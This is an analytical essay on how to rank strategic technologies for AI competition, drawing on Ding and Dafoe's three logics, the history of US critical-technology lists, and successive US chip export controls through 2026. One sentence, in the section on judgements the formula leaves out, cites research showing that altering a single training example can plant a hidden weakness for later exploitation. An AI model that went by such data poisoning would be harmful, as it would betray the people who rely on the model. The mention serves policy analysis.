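| Logic | Important, but no neglected externality | Important externality that rivals share | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | steel since the 1990s | ITER, a 35-nation fusion project | aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | real estate | publications in basic science | recombinant DNA technology |
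| Dependency | wheat | ozone | integrated circuits |

### Why they multiply

Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because they consider each one necessary. An asset that scores zero on any factor isn't strategic, however high its other scores are.

For example, suppose a new method is worth $100 billion a year. If its inventors capture $40 billion, they ignore the other $60 billion when they decide how much to spend on research. If a quarter of that $60 billion gives the home country an advantage over its rivals, then $15 billion matters to a strategist, which is 100 × 0.6 × 0.25. Analysts multiply the factors rather than add them because each one is a share of the previous amount.

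Multiplying can reverse a ranking. Here are two inputs with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Input | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published algorithms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| A middling input | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Published algorithms rank first when the scores are averaged, because two excellent scores make up for a poor one. Rivals can read the same papers however important the algorithms are, so published algorithms drop from first place when the scores are multiplied.

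Multiplying the scores also means their units don't affect the ranking. If an analyst scores importance out of 10 and the other two factors out of 1, every product becomes ten times larger and the order stays the same. If the analyst added the scores, importance would outweigh the other two factors. However, multiplication needs a scale with a true zero. On a scale of 1 to 5, like the one in SCSP's scorecard, an asset with scores of 5, 5 and 1 beats an asset with 3, 3 and 2, by 25 to 18. If the analyst relabels the same scale 0 to 4, the products are 0 and 4, and the order reverses.

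### Ranking six AI inputs

The next table applies the formula to six inputs, scored from the point of view of an American official concerned about China. The scores are invented, but each is based on something already known about the input.

| Input | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic fabrication | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
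| EUV lithography machines | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Data-centre electricity | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Unpublished training methods | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Published algorithms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Advanced fabrication scores high on externality because each chip designer saves money by relying on TSMC, while the damage from losing TSMC would spread through the whole economy. It scores high on nationalization because the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and would lose a great deal without TSMC. The externality for EUV machines comes from their sale, because a toolmaker earns revenue when it sells a machine to a rival country but doesn't bear the harm to other countries' security.

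Memory gets only 0.5 for externality because its customers are already acting on the shortage. Electricity also gets 0.5, because developers pay for their own supply but have little reason to improve the shared grid. Electricity's nationalization score is the highest in the table, since nobody can send a power station's output across the Pacific. Companies guard their unpublished methods, though probably less carefully than would be best for the country, and the methods tend to leak or get rediscovered.

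The top of this ranking is fairly stable. Changing any single score by 0.1 leaves the top three inputs in the same places. Even if every score were wrong by 0.1 in the direction that most hurt advanced fabrication, it would still rank third or higher.

The positions of the bottom three are much less secure. If the externality score for memory drops from 0.5 to 0.4, memory falls behind unpublished methods. If the nationalization score for published algorithms rises from 0.2 to 0.3, they move from last place to fourth. Adding 0.1 raises a score of 0.2 by half but a score of 0.9 by only 11%, so an analyst with a week for research should usually spend it on each input's lowest score.

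For published algorithms, that week might change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over older designs grows with compute, so the country with the most chips may gain the most from a method that anyone can download. Ding and Dafoe observe that the benefits of many infrastructure technologies are concentrated in particular places even when knowledge spreads freely. Raising the nationalization score to 0.5 for this reason gives a product of 0.41 and puts published algorithms third, ahead of electricity. The official still couldn't restrict them, but the high ranking would be a reason to fund open research at home, provided the country also kept its lead in chips.

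### AI as infrastructure, or compute first

Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI and judge the infrastructure logic the most central. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that could transform many industries. The inventor of a better AI method can't charge every hospital and factory that eventually benefits, and the benefits may take a long time to arrive, so private investors will probably spend too little.

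If AI follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, it will need decades and many complementary inventions to spread. Electric power needed the steam turbine to spread through manufacturing, and the turbine arrived about ten years after the dynamo. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study of six general-purpose technologies which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. They recommend more attention to how military units share software and adopt civilian tools.

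They see advantages accumulate in companies such as Facebook and Amazon, where more users supply more data, which improves the models, which attract more users. Among military uses, the strength of this effect varies. A country will struggle to keep a lead in image recognition for reconnaissance, because the technology builds directly on open civilian research. It may keep a lead for longer in complex weapons in which AI is one of many parts.

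They think the dependency logic gets more than its share of attention, perhaps because people who study economic statecraft mostly study sanctions and trade restrictions. They use chipmaking equipment to show the danger of this focus. When they wrote, American firms had about half the world market. A ban on sales to China would use China's dependence against it. But equipment makers need large sales to pay for the next generation of machines, so the ban could weaken American firms and strengthen their competitors in Europe and Japan.

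Suppose that China buys 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment and American firms have half of every market. A ban by the United States alone would cost American firms 15 points of their 50% share of world sales, or 30% of their revenue. If European and Japanese firms took over all those sales, their combined share would rise from 50% to 65%, and China would lose very little. If the European and Japanese governments joined the ban, China would lose far more and their firms would not benefit, though Chinese toolmakers would have a large market to themselves.

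Many strategists would still put compute first, with good reason. Ding and Dafoe published their paper in 2021, before ChatGPT, and assumed that AI would spread slowly. If a country's economy grows 1% a year faster than its rival's because it adopts AI better, it gains 22% on the rival over twenty years but only 2% over two. Strategists who expect a few developers to build decisive systems within several years will therefore care much more about who has the chips than about how quickly hospitals adopt AI. Widespread use also takes compute, since serving more users requires more chips. Governments can act on compute because they can find it, count it and deny access to it.

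Ding and Dafoe's analysis supports part of this case. They say that chips, like oil, have exhibited all three logics. Their claim about infrastructure concerns AI as a whole, and a technology can be strategic mainly for its wide benefits even when one of its inputs is strategic mainly because a rival could cut it off.

But the formula also shows why "compute first" is too broad a conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI, so it is hard to argue that they neglect to buy chips. They are more likely to neglect the risk that their chip supply will be cut off, or how selling chips affects national security. A government that accepts the argument for compute should therefore focus on where chips come from and who gets them, and leave most of the buying to companies.

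How much weight each position deserves depends mainly on how soon AI's largest effects will come and whether they will come from the best models or from widespread use. A government that doesn't know can pursue both, because sharing software between ministries costs little and doesn't reduce anyone's supply of chips.

### American lists of critical technologies

In the late 1980s, Japan looked capable of overtaking American industry, and officials, trade associations and academics in the United States responded with dozens of lists of "critical technologies". Ding and Dafoe use this period as their main case of what happens without a clear idea of what "strategic" means.

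In the National Academy of Engineering's *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991), Mary Ellen Mogee compared six of the lists. High-performance computing, microelectronics, data storage and optoelectronics each appeared on five, and artificial intelligence on four. Mogee took this overlap as a sign of strong consensus but warned that it might reflect fashion. She found little original research in most of the reports and "little or no guiding theoretical framework". According to the review, some entries were also so broad that trying to lead in all of them would amount to trying to lead in everything.

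One list came from the National Critical Technologies Panel, 13 experts from government and the private sector whom Congress had asked to identify technologies essential to national security and prosperity. Mogee's summary gives ten criteria the panel used for what is "critical", several with short definitions. They include industrial competitiveness, energy security, the size of the eventual market, and vulnerability if only foreign countries had the technology. Ding and Dafoe therefore seem too harsh when they write that the panel gave no criteria. But the panel didn't explain how to use the ten criteria to reach a decision. It named 22 technologies and declined to rank them because many depended on one another.

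The third review in the series, the White House's *National Critical Technologies Report* (1995), did have a rule, but it was easy to satisfy because a technology had to meet only one of eight criteria. One criterion, that private firms would invest too little without federal support, was close to Ding and Dafoe's externality, but a technology could qualify without meeting it. The final list had 27 broad technology areas. The choice of rule greatly affects how many of the six AI inputs scored above would qualify. If a score of 0.7 counts as meeting a criterion, all six meet at least one of the three criteria, but only advanced fabrication and EUV machines meet all three.

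Broad categories also led officials to misjudge the country's high-tech trade. In 1986 the Department of Commerce reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, which prompted a series of councils and commissions. The department had counted everything those industries traded, including scales and cash registers. Ding and Dafoe, citing Abbott (1991), report that a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus when analysts counted high-tech products instead.

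In a Census Bureau working paper, *Measuring the Trade Balance in Advanced Technology Products*, Abbott, McGuckin and colleagues (1989) argued for counting trade by product rather than by industry. They found that American trade in high-technology products was surprisingly healthy, and that some of the weakness lay in low-technology goods made by high-tech industries. *U.S. Trade Balance in Technology Products* explains that counting by industry can also make a country look stronger, because including these goods tends to overstate its high-tech exports.

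ITIF's *The Alarming Performance of US Advanced Technology Product Trade* (2026) uses the Census Bureau's product groups and finds that American trade has deteriorated sharply in most of them over two decades. The largest shifts were with the European Union and Mexico, several times larger than the shift with China. These findings will alarm an official who cares about total American industry more than one who scores nationalization only against China.

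The US government applied the label "strategic" too broadly in 1986, when it treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and got Japan and other countries to limit their exports for five years. Many of the tools were standard models that several countries could supply, so the United States was in little danger of losing access to them. The limits even held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were making the United States less dependent on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on a few specialised types, such as machines for grinding ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

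Suppose 90% of machine tools by value had a dependency score of 0.1 and the specialised 10% scored 0.9. The industry average would be 0.18. Officials who looked only at this average would miss the specialised tools. If they considered only the specialised tools, they might restrict the entire industry, which is roughly what happened.

Assessments of biotechnology had a similar problem. Four influential reports called it critical and mostly discussed its medical uses, but none examined whether existing federal funding was enough. In terms of the formula, they assessed importance but not externality. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did examine funding, and suggested that lawmakers consider cutting money for basic biomedical research, where private work was going well, and moving it to agriculture, chemicals and waste management.

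Military planners missed a dependency on rayon. In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of the rayon fibres required for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. Engineers could have approved another supplier or adapted another fibre, but the existing stock would have run out before they finished. The government and the aerospace industry eventually made a deal to keep Avtex open. In its lists, which began the following year, the Pentagon judged technologies by what they did for the long-term superiority of weapons, and an ordinary textile fibre would never have scored well on that test. A search limited to foreign suppliers would also have missed the dependency, because Avtex was American.

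Ding and Dafoe also count software among the neglected assets, although the Pentagon put "software producibility" on its 1990 list. They argue that officials saw its importance but overlooked the benefits of common standards. The military was using 400 programming languages and variations, and software problems delayed or sank several weapons programmes. The Pentagon tried to make everyone use a new language, Ada, but the office in charge never had more than $7 million to promote it across the department. The air force didn't attend a meeting on common standards, which left a new fighter, one of the most complex software projects of the time, outside the effort. Ada also moved military programmers further from commercial software, which was improving faster. One executive in the defense secretary's office thought adopting an existing language would have worked better.

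This example gives the theory less support than the others. Pentagon leaders knew that scattered software was a problem and tried to fix it, but the services refused to cooperate. A clearer definition of "strategic" might have improved the choice of language, but it probably wouldn't have persuaded the air force to attend the meeting.

Officials sometimes set the right priorities. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel, though the steel market was far larger. Supercomputer makers learned from each generation how to build the next one, while steelmaking had become a standard process that other countries could copy. By 1993 American firms had 85% of the European public-sector market for supercomputers.

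Caroline Wagner and Steven Popper reviewed the lists in 2003 and concluded, according to Ding and Dafoe, that they had had little formal effect on federal technology policy. The Defense Science Board's *R&D Strategy for the 1990s* noted that the Pentagon had lists of critical technologies but no comprehensive investment strategy. Ding and Dafoe attribute part of the lists' limited effect to confusion over the definition, but they accept that American government is decentralised and was ideologically opposed to picking winners. Those obstacles might have limited even a list with perfect criteria.

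In *New Forces at Work*, written for the White House, Popper, Wagner and Larson (1998) had already asked business leaders which technologies were critical instead of drawing up another list. *Critical Technologies* (Popper, 1998) summarises interviews with managers from 39 firms. The managers gave much more prominence to energy, the environment and living systems when they spoke as technically informed members of the public than when they spoke for their companies. This is good evidence that a survey of companies will miss technologies with large externalities unless the interviewer asks about them separately.

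Governments haven't settled the matter since. NNCTA found that the United States still had no operational definition of "criticality". SCSP's *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies* counted 112 technology lists from several countries, all published or updated since 2022.

### Judgements the formula doesn't supply

Ding and Dafoe do not specify the level of detail. An analyst could score "compute", "chips", "advanced logic fabrication" or a single machine in the factory, and as the machine-tool case shows, the choice can determine the result. Entries can also overlap. EUV machines matter because advanced factories use them, so a table that lists both counts some of that importance twice. This double counting is harmless if the official only wants to know what to look at first, but it would distort a budget that divided money in proportion to the products of the scores.

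They offer no procedure for measuring the factors either. They describe all three as continuous but use only zeros and ones in their table. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and replacement times can help narrow the range of plausible scores for dependency, and the amount that private companies already spend can do the same for underinvestment. Someone still has to turn this evidence into a number, and one careful analyst might reasonably give memory 0.4 for externality while another gives it 0.7. Writing the scores down at least lets them see where they disagree.

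Ding and Dafoe say that an asset with several logics is more strategic, other things being equal, but they don't explain how to combine them. A separate product for each logic would be clearer than a single externality score, which would hide conflicts between the logics. For example, a ban on equipment sales helps under the dependency logic but hurts under the cumulative one.

The three logics may not be complete. Ding and Dafoe sketch a fourth, the "poisoned chalice", for cases where an adversary can tamper with something upstream. They cite research showing that changing a single example in a training dataset can create a hidden weakness that an attacker later exploits. Training data scores low on dependency because it has many sources, but that also makes this kind of tampering easier.

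A high strategic level also isn't a reason to subsidise anything. Ding and Dafoe warn that waste, lobbying and displaced private investment could outweigh the benefits of correcting a market failure. The formula has no factor for how much a government can achieve. An official could add one, and multiplying by it would again make sense, because a government should spend little time on an important problem that nobody can affect.

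Ding and Dafoe say that their cases illustrate the theory but don't prove it. They predict that states which identify strategic assets better will tend to gain wealth and power, other things being equal, but too many other things change at once for anyone to test this fully. For example, Japan's later economic troubles hurt its machine-tool industry and removed the long-term danger to the United States, so a better policy in 1986 might have made no visible difference.

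They also applied their framework years after the events, when they could see which worries had proved unfounded. They concede that finding assets wrongly labelled strategic is an easy test, because interest groups always want the label. Finding strategic assets that were overlooked, such as rayon, is a harder test, and the evidence for it is a couple of cases. A fairer test would have analysts score technologies now and check the scores later. NNCTA estimates that it can take 10 to 30 years or more for the outcome of a critical technology policy to become clear.

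### Replacing the third factor for global risk

Ding and Dafoe's theory is for states in competition. They say it also works for states with other aims, such as one that relies on soft power, but the nationalization factor always measures whether one country gains or loses more than its rivals. They give the ozone layer 1 for importance, 1 for externality and 0 for nationalization, so its strategic level is zero. But for someone concerned with global catastrophe, the ozone layer deserves attention precisely because everyone suffers if it disappears.

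Such an analyst could replace nationalization with the effect of faster progress on global risk, scored from −1 to 1, with positive numbers for technologies that make a catastrophe less likely. The externality factor would also have to be broader. Ding and Dafoe look for effects that firms and armed services ignore, and they expect the state to deal with them. But a state may ignore harm to other countries, as a firm ignores harm to its neighbours, so the analyst also has to include effects that governments ignore.

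These scores are again invented, and keep the first two factors the same for both purposes:

| Technology | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level | Effect on global risk | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic fabrication | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | −0.3 | −0.22 |
| Published algorithms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.4 | −0.32 |
| Interpretability tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.08 | +0.6 | +0.25 |
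| Air filtering and virus detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.8 | +0.38 |

An analyst of global risk ranks air filtering and virus detection first because they would protect people in every country. A state focused on competing with its rivals ranks them last because they give no nation an advantage. Published algorithms matter to both. The state sees a benefit that it can't keep to itself, and the analyst worries that anyone with enough chips could use them to build more capable AI. When multiplying the judgements gives a large negative number, the technology deserves attention as something to slow down or monitor.

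The score for chip fabrication measures only what would happen if fabrication advanced faster. An agreement between governments to inspect chip factories could lower risk even if better factories raised it, so inspection needs its own row in the table. Without it, the analyst would rank fabrication last and overlook one of the few places where a treaty could be enforced.

A technology that is equally likely to score +0.6 or −0.6 has an expected score of zero, so this formula would drop it from the list even though studying it could be very valuable. Keeping two lists is safer. One ranks technologies to speed up or slow down by their expected score, and the other ranks technologies to study by how large their effect could be in either direction.

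## Revising the ranking: official lists and chip export controls

Rankings of technologies go out of date. An analyst who gives memory a low externality score because customers are already paying for new factories will have to reassess that score when the factories open. Governments' lists of critical technologies, and the export controls that rest on similar judgements, also go out of date. Governments revise both fairly often, but they seldom write down in advance what would show they were wrong. That makes it hard to tell whether a revision came from new evidence or from a change of officials.

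### Writing down what would change a judgement

For each important judgement, an analyst can record the claim, what people would observe if it were false, an indicator to follow, the level of the indicator that triggers a review, and the date of the next check. A foundation watching technologies until 2031 might keep a record like this, with trigger levels that are invented:

| Claim | What people would see if it were false | Indicator | Level that triggers a review | Next check |
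|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory will limit AI chip production until the end of 2027 | unsold memory while chips wait for another part | price of high-bandwidth memory | two quarters of falling prices | every quarter |
| China's own chips can't support frontier training | very large sites running on Chinese chips | largest known Huawei site as a share of Colossus 2 | 20%, up from 7% in 2026 | September 2027 |
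| A frontier training run needs one large site | a frontier model trained across several distant sites | developers' technical reports | one well-documented case | each major release |

The date stops people from defending a failed claim by postponing it a year. The trigger only starts a review, because an indicator can move for more than one reason. For example, average memory prices might fall because customers switched to an older, cheaper type, even if the newest memory is as scarce as before.

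Suppose the foundation is 60% confident in the memory claim, which makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5. It thinks prices would have a 20% chance of falling for two quarters if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If prices do fall for two quarters, the odds halve to 0.75, because the fall is twice as likely if the claim is false. The foundation's confidence drops to 0.75/1.75, or 43%, so it now thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. Whether it should change a grant depends on what the grant costs and how much it would achieve if the claim is true and if it is false.

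If prices don't fall, confidence should rise to 67%, because steady prices are more likely when memory is scarce. People who revise their estimates only after dramatic news miss this increase.

A second, equally strong piece of evidence would lower confidence from 43% to 27% if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper articles about the same price index count as one piece of evidence because they rely on the same data.

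### Changes of evidence and changes of aim

An entry can also move because the analysts' aim has changed, even if they have learned nothing new about the technology. If the foundation shortened its horizon from 2031 to 2028, it might drop neuromorphic chips without any new evidence about them. The record should therefore give a reason for each change. To check whether new facts explain a change, analysts can ask whether those facts alone would have moved the entry under the old aim.

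The Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six in November 2025, according to *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025). The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics in dangerous or difficult places, quantum and battlefield information, large-scale production of directed-energy weapons, and large-scale production of hypersonic weapons. *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025), from the Pentagon's own news service, also counts six.

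The cut is smaller than it looks. A department spokesman said that three of the old areas (future wireless networks, integrated sensing and cyber, and quantum science) would go into the new quantum and battlefield portfolio. Counting those three separately would give eight areas instead of six.

Microelectronics and renewable energy left the Defense Department's list of critical technologies. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said he wanted to stop each new chief from adding favourite subjects, and that technologies off the list could still be important and get money. According to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*, he aimed to deliver new capabilities in three years or less, leaving long-term innovation to DARPA and basic research to universities. The department had therefore shortened its horizon, so the removal of microelectronics is almost no evidence that chips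 now matter less in war.

### How the other official lists change

The White House first published its list of critical and emerging technologies, the best-known American list, in 2020 and revised it in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The National Science Foundation keeps a separate list under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the European Commission published its own in 2023.

| List | Number of areas | Test for inclusion | When officials revise it |
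|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 18 in 2024, 14 in 2026 | critical importance to national security, now or later | at least every two years, under the 2024 arrangements |
| Pentagon | 14 in 2023, 6 in 2025 | usefulness to the armed forces, with delivery soon | when its research chief decides |
| National Science Foundation | at most 10 | effect on up to five national challenges | every year |
| European Union | 10 in 2023 | three criteria on transformation, military use and human rights | as technology develops, with no fixed date |

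For the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), experts from 18 departments, agencies and offices named subfields that their own organisations thought might be critical. This method helps avoid omissions but makes it hard to keep the list short. The council warned readers not to treat the list as a ranking of priorities for policy or funding.

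The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) updated the list in August 2026, thirty months after the previous version. To be on the 2024 list, a technology had to be "potentially significant" to national security, and agencies could choose whether to consult the list. The 2026 strategy describes a narrower set of technologies that are or may become critically important, and directs relevant agencies to give each area a dedicated place in their research. A technology on both lists may therefore have gained a good deal of official support without any new evidence about it.

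Most of the reduction from 18 to 14 came from merging categories. Materials joined manufacturing, autonomous systems joined AI, and work on human-machine interfaces went into other areas. Only gas turbine engines were dropped entirely, and the list gives no reason for dropping them. Aircraft engines were Ding and Dafoe's main example of the cumulative logic, so either their example or the deletion needs to be reconsidered.

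In 2024 the energy entry covered renewable power, batteries, grid connections and nuclear energy, but in 2026 only nuclear energy still had its own area. The 2026 list also dropped data centres. Evidence about AI does not easily explain these changes, since data centres had grown and electricity had become harder to get. A more likely reason is a preference for one kind of power station over another.

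Other changes fit technical developments better. The AI area now includes interpretability and control, distributed machine learning, and methods that let models keep learning after training. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* also notes new entries for post-quantum cryptography and for integrated photonics, which puts optical components on chips. Readers should be careful about drawing conclusions from omissions, though. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* is right that open-weight models don't appear, but the strategy says its subfields are only illustrations. (The article also counts 15 areas, where the strategy lists 14.)

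Congress gave the National Science Foundation stricter instructions in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The foundation's director can name no more than ten technology areas. Congress's initial list already had ten, so the director must remove or merge areas to add a new one. The director may change an area because national needs have shifted or because the United States or another country has moved ahead or fallen behind. After each annual review, the director has to tell Congress why each area is on the list and how any changes affect researchers.

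The law also requires the director to commission an outside review by August 2027. The National Academies will examine how officials chose the areas and whether federal investment in them produced new factories and jobs. This is the only one of the four arrangements with a date for checking results, although five years is too soon to judge many research projects.

The European list began with published criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) sets out three: whether a technology could transform other sectors, whether it has both civil and military uses, and whether it could be misused to violate human rights. The American tests do not include the third criterion, which could raise the rank of surveillance technology that adds nothing to economic or military power.

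The Commission chose four of its ten areas for risk assessment first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. It told member states that the list did not mean any particular measure would follow. Officials would first judge how much damage each weakness could do, how likely that damage was, and where the chokepoints were. *Six critical technologies under EU scrutiny for economic security risks* (Pandiello, 2025) reports that six more technologies joined the review in June 2025.

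By December 2025 the four assessments were complete, and the European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) came closer to setting a trigger. One sign of a high-risk dependency is that a single outside country, or its companies, controls 60% or more of the EU's supply. Other signs include importance to many sectors, importance to defence, and a supplier country that has already used trade as a weapon. The 60% threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish friendly suppliers from hostile ones. If European buyers relied on TSMC for advanced logic chips as much as the rest of the world does, Taiwan would be far above the threshold. The last sign, a record of using trade as a weapon, distinguishes suppliers that might really cut Europe off from suppliers like Taiwan.

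### Directions and limits before dates

NNCTA wrote in 2023 that earlier lists had "often been little more than reflections of stakeholder interests". It compared three recent American lists, from the White House, the Pentagon and the CHIPS and Science Act, and found significant overlap in 11 of the 18 rows of its table. That much agreement is weak support for any one entry, as it was with the reports of the 1980s and 1990s.

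NNCTA also found that the United States lacked timely data on what other countries could do. For example, its researchers found that China had the largest share of the papers that start new lines of research, although people had assumed that China published more scientific papers but Americans were more likely to open up new fields. The researchers described their measures as initial and said experts needed to examine them field by field, so a sensible official would become less confident in the old assumption without reversing it.

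NNCTA recommended a permanent assessment body for Congress and the executive branch, modelled partly on DARPA. Managers with technical knowledge would serve limited terms, choose important questions and bring together researchers from different disciplines to answer them. This might produce better evidence, but officials would still have to be willing to act on findings that count against a programme an agency supports.

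NNCTA's most useful advice for revising a ranking is to work out which direction a technology is moving and what limits its progress before trying to forecast exact dates. Predicted dates have often been wrong. The price of solar energy in 2019 was already below what experts had expected for 2030. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, because enthusiasts habitually underestimate the work needed to turn a demonstration into a product. Decades of theory and experiments on high-temperature superconductors have produced no pattern that a forecaster could extend.

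To match Nvidia, Chinese companies would first need a large supply of high-bandwidth memory and a way to print very fine circuits without ASML's newest machines. An analyst can track progress on each instead of guessing the year China will catch up.

But some policies require dates. If an export control is meant to gain time, its value depends on how much time it gains.

### The beliefs behind the 2022 controls

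The American controls on AI chips are a good case for studying revision because officials have changed them repeatedly since October 2022. Ben Buchanan, one of the people behind the controls, had argued in 2020 that policymakers neglected computing power. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said which of his beliefs had held up.

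Buchanan says he arrived convinced, though he couldn't prove it, that AI would matter greatly to national security and that computing power was central to progress in AI. A 2020 paper on scaling laws and the release of GPT-3 had persuaded him and a few colleagues. They expected AI to affect cyber operations, shape competition with China and keep improving as developers used more computing power. He thinks events have confirmed all of this.

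Buchanan is largely right, but these predictions were broad and could all come true even if the controls did nothing to slow China. He also helped design the policy and advises Anthropic and other companies, so he has reasons to judge it favorably. His evidence is more valuable where he says what he would change about the policy.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The chip export controls followed in October. The policy didn't depend on a belief that human-level AI was near. Officials also pointed to nuclear weapons research and codebreaking, which use the same chips.

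### Chip thresholds and the 2023 revision

The Commerce Department had to express this belief in numbers that a customs officer could check. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value the chip handled. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The 2022 rule covered a chip if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

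| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Score per mm² of chip | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The second condition was based on the belief that a slow link would make chips much less useful for large training runs, which need thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in processing scores but had slower links. Chinese companies could legally buy them, and engineers could partly make up for the slower links with better software.

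In October 2023 the department dropped the link condition. The rule now covered any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also covered smaller chips with a high enough score for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Officials had the same aim as in 2022, but they had seen how companies got round the first rule. Buchanan says that if he could do it again, he would have measured performance relative to size from the start.

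He would also have restricted chipmaking equipment more tightly. The U.S. government could have kept nearly all of it out of China by using its foreign direct product rule, which restricts goods made abroad with American technology. It chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan instead. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, said one result was that officials might list one Chinese factory while the factory across the street, under another subsidiary, could still buy equipment. Schneider also cited a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began.

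That chart is evidence that the rules had not cut off the supply of equipment. Some of the purchases were probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules. If so, the slow negotiations over the controls brought forward the sales the controls were meant to prevent.

### Memory and the diffusion rule

In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Officials had realized that a country could make logic dies and still fail to produce good AI chips because it lacked memory. Buchanan says this step, too, should have come earlier. The delay gave Chinese companies about two years after the first chip rules to stockpile memory.

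The rule also had a gap because it covered only memory sold by itself. Nvidia could still sell the H20, a chip it had designed to stay below the 2023 limits, with memory already attached. The H20's processing score was less than a sixth of the H800's, but its memory was faster. This made it poorly suited to training large models but rather good for running them, since a chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching data. As reasoning models began to use more compute for each answer, a threshold based on processing speed became a weaker measure of a chip's usefulness for AI.

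The Biden administration's last major step, the "diffusion" rule of January 2025, extended controls well beyond China and divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off, and most of the rest faced limits. Each country in this last group could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, plus separate allowances for approved companies and small orders. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

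Officials believed that without quotas, chips would reach China through other countries, or frontier data centres would move to places with weaker security. They also believed that the United States controlled enough of the supply to set terms for almost every country. The second belief is a much stronger claim than the one behind the 2022 controls, because a country that resents a quota can look for another supplier even if it has no dispute with the United States.

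The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The rule had never taken full effect, so the administration could not have based its decision on the results. It weighed sales and diplomacy differently than its predecessor had, and was more confident that spreading American chips would keep other countries from buying Chinese ones.

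### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, citing the risk that the chip would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it said it would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two reasons for the reversal. He wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, which assumes that Chinese companies will put less effort into Huawei's chips if they can buy a fairly good American one. He also said that the decision was part of a trade deal that covered Chinese rare-earth magnets. China had shown that it could withhold these magnets, which American factories needed, and the United States gave up some of its own leverage in return.

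The H20 was the same chip in July as in April, and no test in those three months had shown that it was less useful to the Chinese military. An analyst should therefore record the reversal as a change in the US government's aim and bargaining position, and leave the score for "usefulness of the H20 in China" unchanged.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's processing score is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 threshold. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider applications case by case, subject to conditions that included outside testing and a limit on volume. The administration now aimed to keep some lead, rather than the largest possible lead that Sullivan had sought. It believed the United States could do this by withholding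 only its newest generations of chips, while sales of older ones earned money and kept customers.

Allowing American chips to be sold in China doesn't guarantee that Chinese companies will buy them. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly by questioning its security. That counts against the idea that Beijing would let its developers become dependent on American chips whenever Washington offered them.

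By August 2026, the White House strategy said the administration was updating export controls to keep up with new technology and risks, while removing those that get in the way of American companies. It also called for protecting Americans' genomic, location and health data, partly because foreign rivals could use it to train AI. In effect, the government is trying to control data, a part of the AI triad that is much harder to control than chips. Buchanan pointed out in late 2025 that the administration hadn't yet adopted the tighter rules on chipmaking equipment that its own AI plan supported.

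### What people concluded from DeepSeek

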